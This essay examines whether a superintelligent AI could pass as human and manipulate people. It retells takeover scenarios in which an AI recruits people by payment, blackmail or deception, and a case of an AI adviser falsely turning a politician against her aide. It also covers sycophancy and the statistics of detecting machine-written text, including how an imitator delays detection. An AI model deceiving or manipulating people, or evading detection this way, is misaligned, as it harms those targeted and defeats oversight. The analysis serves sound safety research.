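# Could a superintelligent AI pass as human and manipulate people into serving its aims?

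## Passing as human and manipulating people are two different abilities

Superintelligence usually means an AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including social skills. No such system exists yet. Philosophers and computer scientists write about it largely because people might find it very hard to stop such a capable system if its aims conflicted with their own.

At first, though, it would need people's help. It would run on other people's computers, and software cannot mine copper or repair a power line. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) states that such an AI would rely on human industry for its energy and hardware. Many accounts of AI catastrophe therefore include a stage at which the AI gets people to help. It might try to get an administrator's password, an investor's money, a technician's help in a laboratory, or a minister's help in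 keeping regulators away.

The forum post *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* retells a classic story from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. The AI learns to design DNA that codes for useful molecular parts. It emails the designs to laboratories that make DNA to order and ship it by courier. Then it finds somebody online who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into receiving the vials and mixing them. The chemistry is speculative, but the story describes three ways to recruit a helper, each of which takes a different ability. None of them strictly requires the AI to pass as a person.

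### Bostrom's "social manipulation"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early full statement of the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to an online reading group's summary in *Superintelligence 8*, an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, get support and encourage the courses of action it wants. Bostrom's own examples include an AI on an isolated computer that talks its keepers into connecting it to the internet, and one that recruits people to do its physical work.

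Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. Superhuman persuasion, in the ordinary sense, is a much lower standard that requires only persuading people more effectively than the best human persuaders do. AI systems already met it in the text chats set up for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). An AI could meet either standard without being able to convince every person of every claim. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 forum post, predicts that a powerful AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", but expressly does not predict that it could convince them that 1+1=3.

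Bostrom's account of the skill includes modelling people's psychology, manipulating them and arguing well, but not impersonation. In the takeover he sketches, the AI makes its plans in secret and, as the reading group puts it, "pretends to be nice". The programmers it deceives about its aims know they are dealing with a machine, so it has no need to pass as human.

Bostrom's earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, lists social skills among the things at which a superintelligence would be much smarter than the best human brains. His 2014 book instead says "virtually all domains of interest", a phrase that a 2017 critique, *Don't Fear the Reaper*, calls provocative but fuzzy. If the definition includes social skill, then a superintelligence is socially skilled by definition, which is not evidence that a machine brilliant at physics would also be good with people. Bostrom does argue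 separately that an AI strong at AI research but socially weak could use its research ability to build social skills. Much of the dispute is about whether that would work.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and payment

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. *Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion more narrowly, as changes of belief only, whether or not anyone intended them. But an AI that needs people to serve its aims needs them to act, and people often act without changing their minds. A receptionist who holds the door for a man with a ladder because he asks her to hasn't formed any new belief about him. She has complied, meaning she has done what someone asked, and for many purposes compliance would be enough.

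Manipulation is harder to define. Philosophers usually distinguish it from both rational persuasion and coercion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) shows how little they agree about what it is. Some define it as hidden influence, which fits gaslighting but fits nagging and guilt trips badly, since those are hard for the victim to miss. Others define it as trickery that induces a faulty belief, an unwarranted emotion or a bad reason that looks like a good one. Still others define it as pressure that stops short of force. Joel Rudinow's 1978 analysis, one of the earliest, combined trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as influencing people either by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness.

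A workable definition, close to Rudinow's, is that manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, in ways they would reject if they understood them. Honest argument doesn't meet this definition, because someone who changes her mind for a good reason can learn exactly how the speaker persuaded her and not object.

Deception means deliberately getting someone to believe something false, which can be done without saying anything false. The 2026 forum post suggests that an AI adviser could often mislead people just by highlighting some evidence and ignoring other evidence. On the trickery view, this is manipulation even if all the advice is true.

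In security, social engineering means deceiving people into handing over access, money or information, as opposed to breaking the technical defences. The pretext is the false identity or story that makes the request seem normal, such as a caller's claim to be from the IT department when asking for a password. Passing as human can be part of a pretext, but it deceives people about only one fact. The AI still has to supply the rest of the story, including who this person is and why anyone should do what they ask.

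Payment is different again. A courier who carries a parcel for a fee knows why she is carrying it, and the fee motivates her just as well after she has thought it over. Payment can be combined with deception, as when a customer pays the agreed fee but lies about what the parcel contains. Blackmail, the remaining method in Yudkowsky's story, is a form of coercion.

### Four steps

Could a superintelligence pass as human and manipulate people into serving its aims? The question contains at least four smaller ones, about four things that the AI might have to do:

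1. Pass as human. The target, meaning the person the AI is trying to move, takes it for a person.
2. Gain trust. The target relies on what it tells them and assumes good faith.
3. Obtain one act of compliance, such as a password, a bank transfer or a vial mixed as instructed.
4. Keep many people at work on a long project while others push back.

An AI that can pass as human may still fail to manipulate people. Most people would not send money to a stranger just because the stranger is human. Trust depends on other things, such as a record of being right, apparent motives and time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes an AI that builds significant trust before it manipulates anyone, and then perhaps only nudges a person who is already choosing between two actions.

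Each step can also happen without the one before it. Users of Replika, a companion chatbot that nobody presents as a person, moved fairly quickly to sharing intimate details of their lives with it, according to research that *Artificial Influence* reviews. They showed a kind of trust in the chatbot even though it wasn't imitating a human identity. The example of the receptionist with the door shows that a small favour may need hardly any trust.

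The largest gap lies between a single act and a long project. Psychologists have known for a long time that persuasion can be shallow: Carl Hovland and his colleagues, whose work from 1953 *Artificial Influence* draws on, warned that a person may seem persuaded and show no lasting change in behaviour. Numbers make it worse. Suppose an AI can get any given person to comply nine times out of ten, a rate that any salesperson would envy, and suppose its plan needs twenty particular people, each deciding independently. The chance that all twenty comply is 0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 12%. (The figures are invented; only the arithmetic matters.)

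That calculation understates the AI's chances because the AI could often replace a person who refuses with someone else. But it also overstates them, because people who refuse can report the approach, and people who agree can quit, compare notes or change their minds when a colleague asks what they are doing. An experiment that ends when the conversation ends cannot measure any of this.

### Cases in which the abilities come apart

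In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether LaMDA, a language model trained for conversation, used discriminatory language. While talking to it, he came to believe that the model was sentient. His supervisor dismissed the claim and put him on leave, and he went public. Lemoine knew from the start that he was talking to software, and Google did not want LaMDA to convince anyone that it was sentient. So an AI can persuade someone who knows it is an AI, even by accident. This one case doesn't show how many other people LaMDA would have persuaded.

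The 2026 forum post describes a more dangerous version. A politician has an AI adviser whose warnings keep proving right. When she ignores one, her state pays $40 million for emergency repairs. Later the adviser tells her, falsely, that a longtime human aide is undermining her. She has no more reason to doubt this claim than the many surprising but true ones before it. The adviser never pretends to be human, although some of the constituents' emails that support its story are synthetic, so impersonation plays a secondary part. As a thought experiment, the post shows only that this route to manipulation is coherent.

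For the opposite case, a convincing fake person who fails to persuade, the nearest evidence comes from debt collection. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two randomised field experiments with a loan-collection firm in which AI agents contacted borrowers without disclosing that they were AI. The agents displayed the emotions that the job called for more accurately than human staff did. Yet they did not always collect more money. They beat the staff, by 49% to 94%, only when the emotion suited the situation. A good performance of feeling was therefore not enough. (An undisclosed AI is not necessarily a convincing one, and some borrowers may have guessed.)

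Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, also studied debt collection, but found that AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers at getting late borrowers to repay. Having humans take over the calls after six days closed much of the gap. A year later, however, the borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss later ones. The two studies' results differ on how well an AI can collect a debt, but both indicate that sounding right and getting borrowers to pay are separate abilities.

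An AI that openly pays people for work needs neither ability. The DNA laboratories in Yudkowsky's story, for example, fill orders from strangers as a business, so an AI could tell them what it is and would not have to charm them. It would need only a working means of payment and a laboratory willing to serve it. But it would have to get the money first, and an honest description of the job would put off anyone who objects to its results.

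The two abilities sometimes appear together. Cicero, an AI that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 human players, who learned only afterwards that it was an AI. It won partly by predicting what the other players intended and tailoring its messages accordingly. But Diplomacy players have agreed to bargain with strangers, and the outcome has no stakes outside the game.

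### How language models learn, and what can be inferred from them

Most of the AI systems in this debate are language models. Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, nearly all of it written by people. They then adjust it, commonly by training it towards answers that human judges prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This adjustment can change a model a good deal. It raised GPT-4's score on a test of truthful answering from about 29% to 59%.

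Those who expect convincing imitation argue that the model has learned from more human conversation than any person could read, including persuasion and lying. Those who doubt it reply that predicting human text need not produce anything like human thought. The system may have alien cognition, meaning that its inner workings differ deeply from a person's however human its sentences look, and the difference might show. Before Cicero, Meta's researchers trained an agent to play a version of Diplomacy without messages, using only self-play. It exceeded human performance in a two-player form of the game but did extremely badly alongside bots that had learned from human play. This supports the doubters, because skill learned without human data did not carry over to games with humanlike players. But language models do learn from human data, which favors the other side.

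A superintelligence might come out of this kind of training or a method nobody has invented yet, and none can be tested on judges or borrowers today. All the evidence comes from humans or present systems, so any conclusion about a superintelligence is an extrapolation. A better model may not fail as the debt callers did, but success in a short conversation may not carry over to a longer effort. The political conversations in which Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion lasted a median of 14 minutes, while a covert project could take years.

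How far to extrapolate depends on how much power over people extra intelligence brings. In a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a doubt about this that still stands. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. An elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse but little power over it.

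## The argument that an alien mind could not imitate a human

A superintelligence might think in ways so unlike ours that it could never act human well enough to fool anyone. Any plan that required it to pose as a person would then fail. This doubt is separate from the one raised by Davis's elephant, which is about whether intelligence brings power.

This argument has no canonical statement. The nearest thing to one is a few lines in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk that the programmer Maciej Cegłowski published on his site Idle Words under the same title as Bostrom's book. Cegłowski finds it suspect that any sufficiently smart entity could emulate less intelligent beings "no matter how different their mental architecture". Other writers have defended parts of the argument, often for other purposes. Put together, it might run like this:

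1. People predict one another partly by using their own minds as models. An alien mind cannot do that.
2. Some of what people say depends on having a human body and a human life. A machine has neither.
3. People decide whom to trust by cues that evolved among humans and are hard to fake.
4. Greater intelligence does not by itself give control over other minds, so a superintelligence could not simply think its way around the first three problems.
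5. Therefore an alien superintelligence could not pass as human well enough to manipulate people.

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Rao makes a related objection that is easy to confuse with this one. He argues that people who fear AI take poorly understood human traits, such as intentionality, and imagine "super" versions of them that have no clear meaning. If he is right, much talk of superintelligence is confused, but he does not claim that a machine would be bad at imitating people.

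### Using one's own mind as a model

Philosophers and psychologists call the ability to work out what others think and feel "mindreading", and they have two main accounts of it. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed the first, simulation theory, in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates it with a chess player who wants to predict her opponent's next move. She imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, decides what move she would make, and expects the opponent to make it. According to the theory, she can do this without any general knowledge of how people's minds work.

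The rival account, theory-theory, holds that people rely on a body of knowledge about minds, much of it tacit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* connects this view with a 1956 work by Wilfrid Sellars. On this account, the chess player knows something about how people behave, such as that they get cautious after losing a queen, and reasons from it.

If theory-theory is entirely correct, premise 1 fails, since a machine can learn a theory. If people do simulate, the machine lacks a shortcut that every human has. A mixture of the two is quite possible. The psychologist Josef Perner, who once argued against simulation theory, has since defended a hybrid version of it.

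But even if simulation theory is true, premise 1 also requires simulation to be the only good way of predicting people. An example in the encyclopedia's entry suggests that it isn't. In the example, Lisa is looking at a yellow banana. Most of us would picture what she sees by reusing our own visual system, but a character called Rosanna-the-Super-Reasoner forms the same picture by reasoning from her detailed knowledge of how vision works. The entry uses the example to settle a definition, under which Rosanna's picture doesn't count as a simulation. The thought experiment can't show that anyone could know enough about people to do the same for a whole conversation, but it does show that the idea is coherent.

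Yudkowsky's version is in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Nate Soares. It describes an excellent actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a particular bar. Learning this doesn't make her drunk. Being drunk would make her worse at it, because she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. If a director asks her to play one of the drunks, she can work out what that person would do and do it while sober.

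The comparison is weak because the actress is human, with the same kind of brain as the drunks, and has perhaps been drunk herself. The supplement grants much of this. It says that people predict an angry friend by letting part of themselves be angry, which works because human brains share a basic structure, whereas a language model has to learn to predict people from scratch. The actress therefore shows that a predictor need not turn into the thing it predicts. How well language models predict people is better evidence on whether a mind unlike ours could do it well.

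*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) illustrates the task of predicting the next word with a person making up nonsense: "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." The speaker does this without effort, and any words she picks count as human output. Giving "mongo" a 20% chance after seeing only the first three words would be much harder. The training task therefore doesn't limit a model's skill to that of the people who wrote the text. A mind that good at prediction could also imitate the speaker convincingly without being anything like her.

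One commenter under the post objected that you can't infer much about the score a particular system will reach from the best possible score on a task. That's correct, so the post can't establish how good any real model will become. Another complained that the title's claim about what these models *are* goes beyond the argument, which is about what developers train them on.

Yudkowsky notes in the post that predicting a particular text generally takes more intelligence than producing a realistic one, a point that matters more here than his conclusion. An AI trying to pass as human doesn't have to say "mongo", because any nonsense that a human might say will do. Exact prediction becomes important when the AI impersonates somebody the target already knows, which is much harder than posing as a plausible stranger.

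It is disputed how alien language models are. In the dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a character called Simplicia doesn't find the comparison with an alien actress compelling. Her opponent, Doomimir, answers that she already accepts that a model can write like a human without being one. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that at the level where an AI predicts the next piece of text, a human brain also makes predictions, about the next piece of sense data. The training task alone therefore doesn't show that a model's thinking is alien.

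*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives some evidence that a language model may be less alien than it looks. On this account, a model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training picks out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. Researchers have found that models represent the Assistant's traits with the same internal patterns that represent those traits in characters from the training text. When researchers strengthen the pattern for sarcasm, for instance, the Assistant becomes sarcastic. Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything behind the Assistant has aims of its own.

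Which side is right hardly matters for premise 1. If the models think somewhat as people do, they aren't the alien minds the premise describes. If they don't, their human-sounding text shows that a mind can imitate us fairly well without resembling us. The premise remains largely plausible for a superintelligence that, like Meta's self-play Diplomacy agent, learned nothing from people. Such a system would imitate people badly at first, though it could presumably read what humans have written once it had a reason to.

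### Psychopaths and masking

Some people seem able to work out what others think and feel without sharing the feeling, an ability called cognitive empathy. They are a partial test of premise 1. The popular example is the psychopath, who is supposed to feel nothing for his victims but manipulate them expertly.

*Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* (Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers, 2018) describes an experiment in which male prisoners looked at pictures of a figure standing in a room with dots on the walls. The prisoners had to say how many dots they could see themselves, or how many the figure could see. People are normally slower to report their own view when the figure sees a different number of dots, because they can't help registering what it sees. Prisoners who scored high on psychopathy showed less of this interference, but they could still take the figure's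 view when the task called for it.

This result modestly supports the reply to premise 1, since it suggests that deliberate effort can partly replace an automatic habit. It doesn't support the popular picture, because it doesn't suggest that psychopaths read people better than anyone else does, and counting dots is very different from manipulating someone into giving up their savings.

Many autistic people mask, which means they consciously learn the social behaviour others expect of them and perform it in company. *"Putting on My Best Normal"* (Hull, Petrides and colleagues, 2017) asked 92 autistic adults about this. They described techniques such as forcing themselves to make eye contact, and exhaustion was a common consequence. So people can learn a social performance by conscious study. But autistic people have human minds and human lives, so we can't infer from their experience how far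 something with neither would get. It also isn't clear that imitating a human would exhaust a machine. Imitation takes computation, but a language model already does that computation for every sentence it writes, and it doesn't need to rest afterwards.

### What only a human life could teach

The psychologist Robert French gives the most careful defence of premise 2 in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). In the Turing test, a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a human. French imagines a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. The island's two philosophers will certify a machine as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and bats both fail. French thinks an extremely intelligent machine could fail the Turing test in the same way, because only something that had experienced the world as humans do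 could answer in a perfectly human way.

French meant this as a criticism of the test. But the alien-mind argument also depends on the idea that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still be unable to pass as human.

French's evidence is a kind of question he calls subcognitive, meaning one that reveals the unconscious associations between a person's concepts. In one example, the judge asks for a rating from 0 to 10 of how plausible the invented word "Flugly" is as a child's name for a teddy bear, as the surname of an accountant in a W.C. Fields film, and as the surname of a glamorous female film star. According to French, the sound evokes "snugly" and "cuddly". It also evokes "ugly", which is endearing in a child's toy, as in the Ugly Duckling, but not in a glamorous film star. These associations aren't in any dictionary, and most people couldn't say where their ratings came from.

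Before the test, the judge puts between fifty and a hundred such questions to a sample of people from her own culture and averages their answers. Suppose the averages for the bear, the accountant and the film star are 8, 7 and 1. During the test one candidate answers 7, 8 and 2, which is off by 1 each time, or 3 in all. The other plays safe with 5, 5 and 5, and is off by 3, 2 and 4, or 9 in all. The judge picks the first candidate as the human. (The figures are invented, and three questions would prove very little. How quickly such differences add up is a matter for the mathematics of detection.)

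French argues that these questions can't be excluded as unfair or irrelevant to intelligence, because nobody can separate them from fair ones. "Rate pens as weapons" and "Rate dry leaves as hiding places" use everyday words, but the answers depend on what a person has done with pens and leaves. They also depend on the person's body. A being just like us but with eyes on its knees would have different associations with bicycles, long trousers and crowded hallways, and enough questions would reveal them. A decade later, French (2000) concluded that only "a physical, social and behavioural carbon copy of ourselves" could pass.

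The argument's weak step is the inference that, because these associations come from human experience, a machine must have that experience to acquire them. French considered having programmers enter people's answers by hand, but reasonably rejected the idea because there are practically endless possible made-up words. But people who have hidden in dry leaves also write about it, and a machine could learn the associations from text if enough of the experience is reflected there.

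Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tried this with nothing more than a search engine, AltaVista, which then covered about 350 million web pages. To rate "Flugly" he counted how often a capitalised word beginning with "Flu" turned up within ten words of "actress", "accountant" or "bear", with one further word such as "teddy" to fix the context. He then divided by the number of pages that mentioned the actress, accountant or bear in that context at all:

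| Name for | Pages with a "Flu…" word nearby | All such pages | Share | Rating (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a glamorous actress | 1 | 12,216 | 0.000082 | 1 |
| an accountant in a film | 4 | 21,682 | 0.00018 | 2 |
| a teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 0.00083 | 10 |

The ranking matches French's intuitions, though he might have rated the accountant higher. Turney also gave the search engine French's questions about banana peels, coconut shells and radios as musical instruments, and reports that French seemed to agree the answers were humanlike.

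The result is less impressive than it looks. Three items can come in only six orders, so a random ranking would match French's one time in six. Turney's scale gives the lowest item a 1 and the highest a 10 whatever the question. Many of those 421 bears were probably named Fluffy. Turney, not the machine, turned each question into a search, though he fixed his method before seeing any results and allowed himself one try per question. He did refute the claim that a machine without a body has no access at all to these associations. But he accepted French's larger conclusion and thought that a truly alien intellect would be bound to fail the Turing test.

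Language models have learned from far more text than AltaVista could search, and they don't need anyone to translate the questions. The closest recent trial is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which compared people's ratings of some 4,400 ordinary words with those of several models, including GPT-4. The models agreed well with people on features such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. They agreed less on features tied to the senses, and least on those tied to movement, such as how much an action involves the hands or feet. Models that had also learned from images did better on visual features.

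French was therefore wrong about much of this and partly right about the rest, since a body does teach things that text teaches poorly. But the models in that study are already old, and the improvement from images suggests that other kinds of data could narrow the gap further without the machine having to grow up as a human does.

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, defend a more radical version of premise 2, arguing on mathematical grounds that no machine could fully master human dialogue. First, a conversation depends on more than its latest state, and they hold that such processes cannot be modelled mathematically. Second, conversations vary as much as human culture does, so there could never be enough data to learn from. Third, much of what speakers mean is implicit, and nobody can fully recover it from their words. The third point is close to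 French's.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) responds to Landgrebe and Smith's later book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. He argues that they show at most that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is impossible in principle. Progress in language models has also weakened their argument. These models predict each word from all the previous words that fit in their memory, and they now hold open-ended conversations. Landgrebe and Smith could truthfully say in 2019 that no machine had come close to doing this. In some imitation tests, judges have mistaken language models for people. The book's second edition (2025) keeps the core argument, and the qualifier "in full" still allows Landgrebe and Smith to say that no machine has mastered dialogue yet.

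Even if they are right, they can't help someone who wants to defend the alien-mind argument. They conclude that no machine could equal human intelligence, which would also rule out superintelligence. Anyone who grants that a superintelligence might exist has therefore already rejected their reasoning.

### Trust and its cues

Many people become nervous when they lie and struggle to act normally, and others notice. On a common evolutionary account, the difficulty of lying calmly and the skill of spotting liars developed together over a very long time. A machine that did not evolve alongside people might get the cues wrong and seem "off" to them without their knowing why.

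The same history makes the cues misleading when the other party is a machine. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% of human liars seem nervous, and 30% of honest people do too. Seeming calm is then mild evidence of honesty, since 70% of honest people seem calm and only 40% of liars do. A listener who started at 50% should now think it about 64% likely that a calm speaker is telling the truth. If the speaker is a machine that writes in the same even tone whether or not its statements are true, its calm is no evidence at all, but a listener who judges it by human standards still goes from 50% to 64%. The machine doesn't have to fake anything to gain this trust, because it lacks the nervousness that gives some human liars away.

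Reinforcement learning from human feedback can make this worse. One well-known result is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear. Such a model is warm partly because training selected for seeming warm. Some of that warmth may appear without being selected for. Marks and colleagues report that Claude, Anthropic's model, expresses distress at repeated harmful requests and joy when it fixes a difficult bug, and they know of nothing in its later training that would directly reward either. They think the model is probably predicting what a person in the Assistant's place would feel.

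Premise 3 is right that some cues need a body or a shared past. It's hard to fake turning up for dinner, or having worked at the next desk for ten years. An AI can often avoid the need for such cues by writing or phoning, but a cautious target can insist on them.

### Hawking's cat

Cegłowski argues that a mind far more intelligent than ours may be no more able to "think like a human" than we are to "think like a cat". His example is Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into its carrier. Hawking can model the cat's behaviour and knows a lot about what motivates cats, but if the cat doesn't want to go in, there is nothing he can do, and a career spent studying feline motivation wouldn't change that. Cegłowski expects the objection that choosing a disabled man is cheating, and answers that an AI would also start out able only to talk, because it would be on a server. In a second version of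 the example, Einstein could grab the cat, but he would be relying on force, which has little to do with intelligence, and the cat might do pretty well in a fight.

The example supports premise 4 as stated, because understanding an animal doesn't automatically give anyone control over it. But most ways of manipulating people don't work on a cat. Nobody can lie to a cat about where the carrier is going, bribe it with a promise for next week, or make it worry about its reputation. These methods work on people because people have language, and the AI would have language too.

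The difficulty of thinking like another mind also depends on how much you can learn about it, not just on the size of the gap. A superintelligence could study what humans have written, whereas Hawking had nothing written by cats. It might still have had little practice with live people. Hawking could also have quickly solved his problem by asking someone else to put the cat in the carrier. An AI that can't persuade one person may likewise look for someone else who can.

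The forum post *The Power of Intelligence* raises the subtler objection that there are limits on how well anything, however intelligent, could predict a human brain. That may well be true, but persuasion seldom needs such precision. A salesman makes a living by knowing what works on enough customers, without knowing what any customer's neurons will do next. A limit on prediction would matter more to a plan that needs a particular person to do a particular thing on a particular day.

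### Where an imitation might still slip

The conclusion doesn't follow, because none of the premises shows that a mind that works differently must also behave differently. An internal difference can still affect behavior in some cases, and image recognition suggests that these may be cases someone has to search for deliberately. A program can label ordinary photographs about as well as people do, yet call a panda a gibbon after a change to the pixels too small for anyone to notice. The program was relying on features that people don't use, which ordinary photographs hadn't revealed.

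French's ratings give a judge a way to probe for nonhuman thinking in conversation, but they depend on rules that a deceiver has no reason to follow. In French's version of the test, the judge has two candidates to compare, a set of answers that she collected beforehand, and a machine that must pass as a member of her own culture. If a candidate claims not to speak English, she can conclude at once that the other one is the human. Someone who gets an email has no second candidate and probably no suspicion. The AI can also choose an identity that makes the ratings less useful, such as a supplier abroad who writes stiff English and wouldn't be expected to know whether "Flugly" is a good name for a film star.

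The imitation is also weak where the training data are thin. Existing models make odd mistakes there, and Marks and colleagues collect several in which a model describes itself as if it were human. A Claude model running a small vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. The researchers attribute these mistakes to the models drawing on human characters in their training text. The claim about the blazer sounds human, but the customer would discover it was false when nobody came to deliver the goods. A false identity has to fit the facts of the target's life, including what the boss said on Tuesday and who has fallen out with whom. Hardly any of that is in any model's training data, so an AI would have to find it out, as a human impostor does.

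## How long an imitation can last before it is detected

French's judge catches the machine by asking many questions and adding up small differences in the answers. The same method works on ordinary emails and chats, where a judge reads messages that all come from one source and has to decide whether that source is a person or a machine. The accuracy she can reach depends on how differently the two write and how many messages she sees.

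### One message

Imagine a list of every possible message. A person would send each one with some probability, and so would the machine. Write H(x) for the person's probability of sending message x and M(x) for the machine's. The total variation distance, or TV, adds up the gaps between the two and halves the total:

TV = ½ Σ |H(x) − M(x)|

TV is the largest gap between the two sources in how often they send any kind of message. If 10% of the person's messages and 15% of the machine's open with a pleasantry, and they don't otherwise differ, TV is 0.05. It is 0 if the sources write identically and 1 if they have no possible message in common.

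The judge's best method is to pick whichever source was more likely to send the message. Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?* that even this method sometimes fails, because a message that both sources could have written doesn't contain the information she needs to tell which one did. If the two sources are equally likely to begin with, she is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the sources' message distributions. At a TV of 0.05, she is right 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

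Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, put the limit in terms of AUROC, a common measure of how good a detector is. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve".) A detector gives each text a score for how machine-like it looks. AUROC is the probability that a random machine text gets a higher score than a random human one, so guessing earns 0.5 and perfect detection earns 1. For any detector,

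AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The limit holds because the share of machine texts a detector rightly flags can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. Averaging the highest possible share of rightly flagged machine texts over every false-alarm rate gives the formula. At a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so given one human text and one machine text, even the best detector would rate the human text as more likely to be machine-written about a third of the time. To catch 90% of machine texts while wrongly flagging only 1% of human ones, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89.

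Sadasivan and colleagues expect the total variation (TV) between AI and human text to shrink as models improve. In their tests on real text, larger versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, came closer to human web pages than smaller versions did. To estimate this, they had to sort the model's whole vocabulary into five groups. These results are weak evidence about today's chat systems, which developers train further to give answers people like rather than to write typical human prose. But an AI trying to pass as human would aim to reduce TV.

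### Many messages

These limits apply when a judge sees only a single message. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a judge often has much more to go on, such as the whole posting history of a suspicious social media account. If the messages are independent and the two sources differ at all, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of messages from each source approaches 1 as the collections grow.

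TV is awkward to work with here, because its value for one message doesn't settle its value for a hundred. The Bhattacharyya coefficient, BC, is easier:

BC = Σ √(H(x) × M(x))

BC is 1 for identical sources and smaller the more they differ. For n independent messages it becomes BC multiplied by itself n times, and with equal odds the best judge's chance of error is at most ½ × BCⁿ. (Her exact chance of error is half the sum, over everything she might see, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product.)

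Take the pleasantry again, in 10% of human messages and 15% of the machine's:

BC = √(0.10 × 0.15) + √(0.90 × 0.85) ≈ 0.1225 + 0.8746 = 0.9971

The bound on the judge's error rate, ½ × 0.9971ⁿ, falls to 0.05 at about 800 messages, so that many are enough for 95% accuracy. The judge counts the pleasantries in those messages, expecting about 80 from a person and 120 from the machine, and sets her cutoff near 100. The bound overstates how many messages she needs, and an approximate direct calculation gives about 470.

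The table gives the same calculation for some other habits. (All the percentages are invented.)

| Human messages with the habit | Machine messages with the habit | TV for one message | Best accuracy from one message | Messages that guarantee 95% accuracy | Messages needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 0.05 | 52.5% | 800 | 470 |
| 10% | 12.5% | 0.025 | 51.3% | 2,900 | 1,700 |
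| 10% | 11% | 0.01 | 50.5% | 17,300 | 10,200 |
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 | 52.5% | 90 | 45 |

Shrinking the difference from five percentage points to one makes the judge's task more than twenty times as long. This roughly matches Chakraborty and colleagues' rule that the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV².

That rule overestimates the number of messages needed in the last row, where the habit is one that people never show. The TV is the same as in the first row, but the judge needs about a tenth as many messages, because a single instance identifies the machine. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) uses a case of this kind, in which the number grows only with 1/TV. So a rare absurdity exposes an imitator much sooner than slightly overusing a common phrase. The AI shopkeeper that promised to deliver goods in a navy blue blazer made roughly this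 sort of mistake, although people also promise to turn up and then don't.

An imitator can delay detection by mixing in text that is no different from human writing. If half the machine's messages are like that, its 15% becomes 12.5%, and the guaranteed number rises from 800 to 2,900. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) gives a general proof that the number of sentences a detector needs rises with the share of human-like passages.

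Software can help the judge detect an imitation sooner by counting habits that people miss. BC multiplies across unrelated habits just as it does across messages. With twenty such habits, each at 10% against 15%, the guaranteed number of messages drops from 800 to 40. A fairly simple program can keep all twenty counts, which no ordinary reader does. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, a classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 73% with one text and 97% with two from the same source. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, doubling the evidence would raise 73% to only about 81%, so something else in the set-up probably helped.

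Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that any difference between human and AI writing, however small, can be detected with enough text. This is true in their model but may have no practical use. If a feature appears in 10% of a person's messages and 10.1% of an imitator's, their guarantee applies only after about 1.7 million messages, which would take more than two hundred years at twenty a day. An imperfect imitator could therefore go undetected for longer than a human judge would live.

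### What the model leaves out

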